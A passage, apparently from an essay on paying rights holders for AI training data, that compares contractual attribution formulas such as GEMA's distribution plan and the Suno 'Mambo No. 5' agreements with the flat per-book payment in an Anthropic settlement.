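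These objections are less serious for a contract than for a court case, because the parties can agree on a formula without claiming that it measures causation. Collecting societies already use such formulas. The agreements for "Mambo No. 5" in the Suno case show how informal they can be, since one version divided the income according to GEMA's distribution plan and another gave each party a third. GEMA's 2025 plan had no category for AI uses, and it assigned uncategorised income to existing categories.

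A flat payment for each work avoids both problems. The Anthropic settlement pays roughly the same amount for every book on the list, whether Claude memorised it or barely learned from it. This is crude, but an author can check whether a book is on the list, and nobody can increase their share by choosing a different attribution method. Paying by influence would be worth the extra cost only if the scores tracked each work's value closely enough for the owners to accept them, which nobody has yet shown for a large commercial model.
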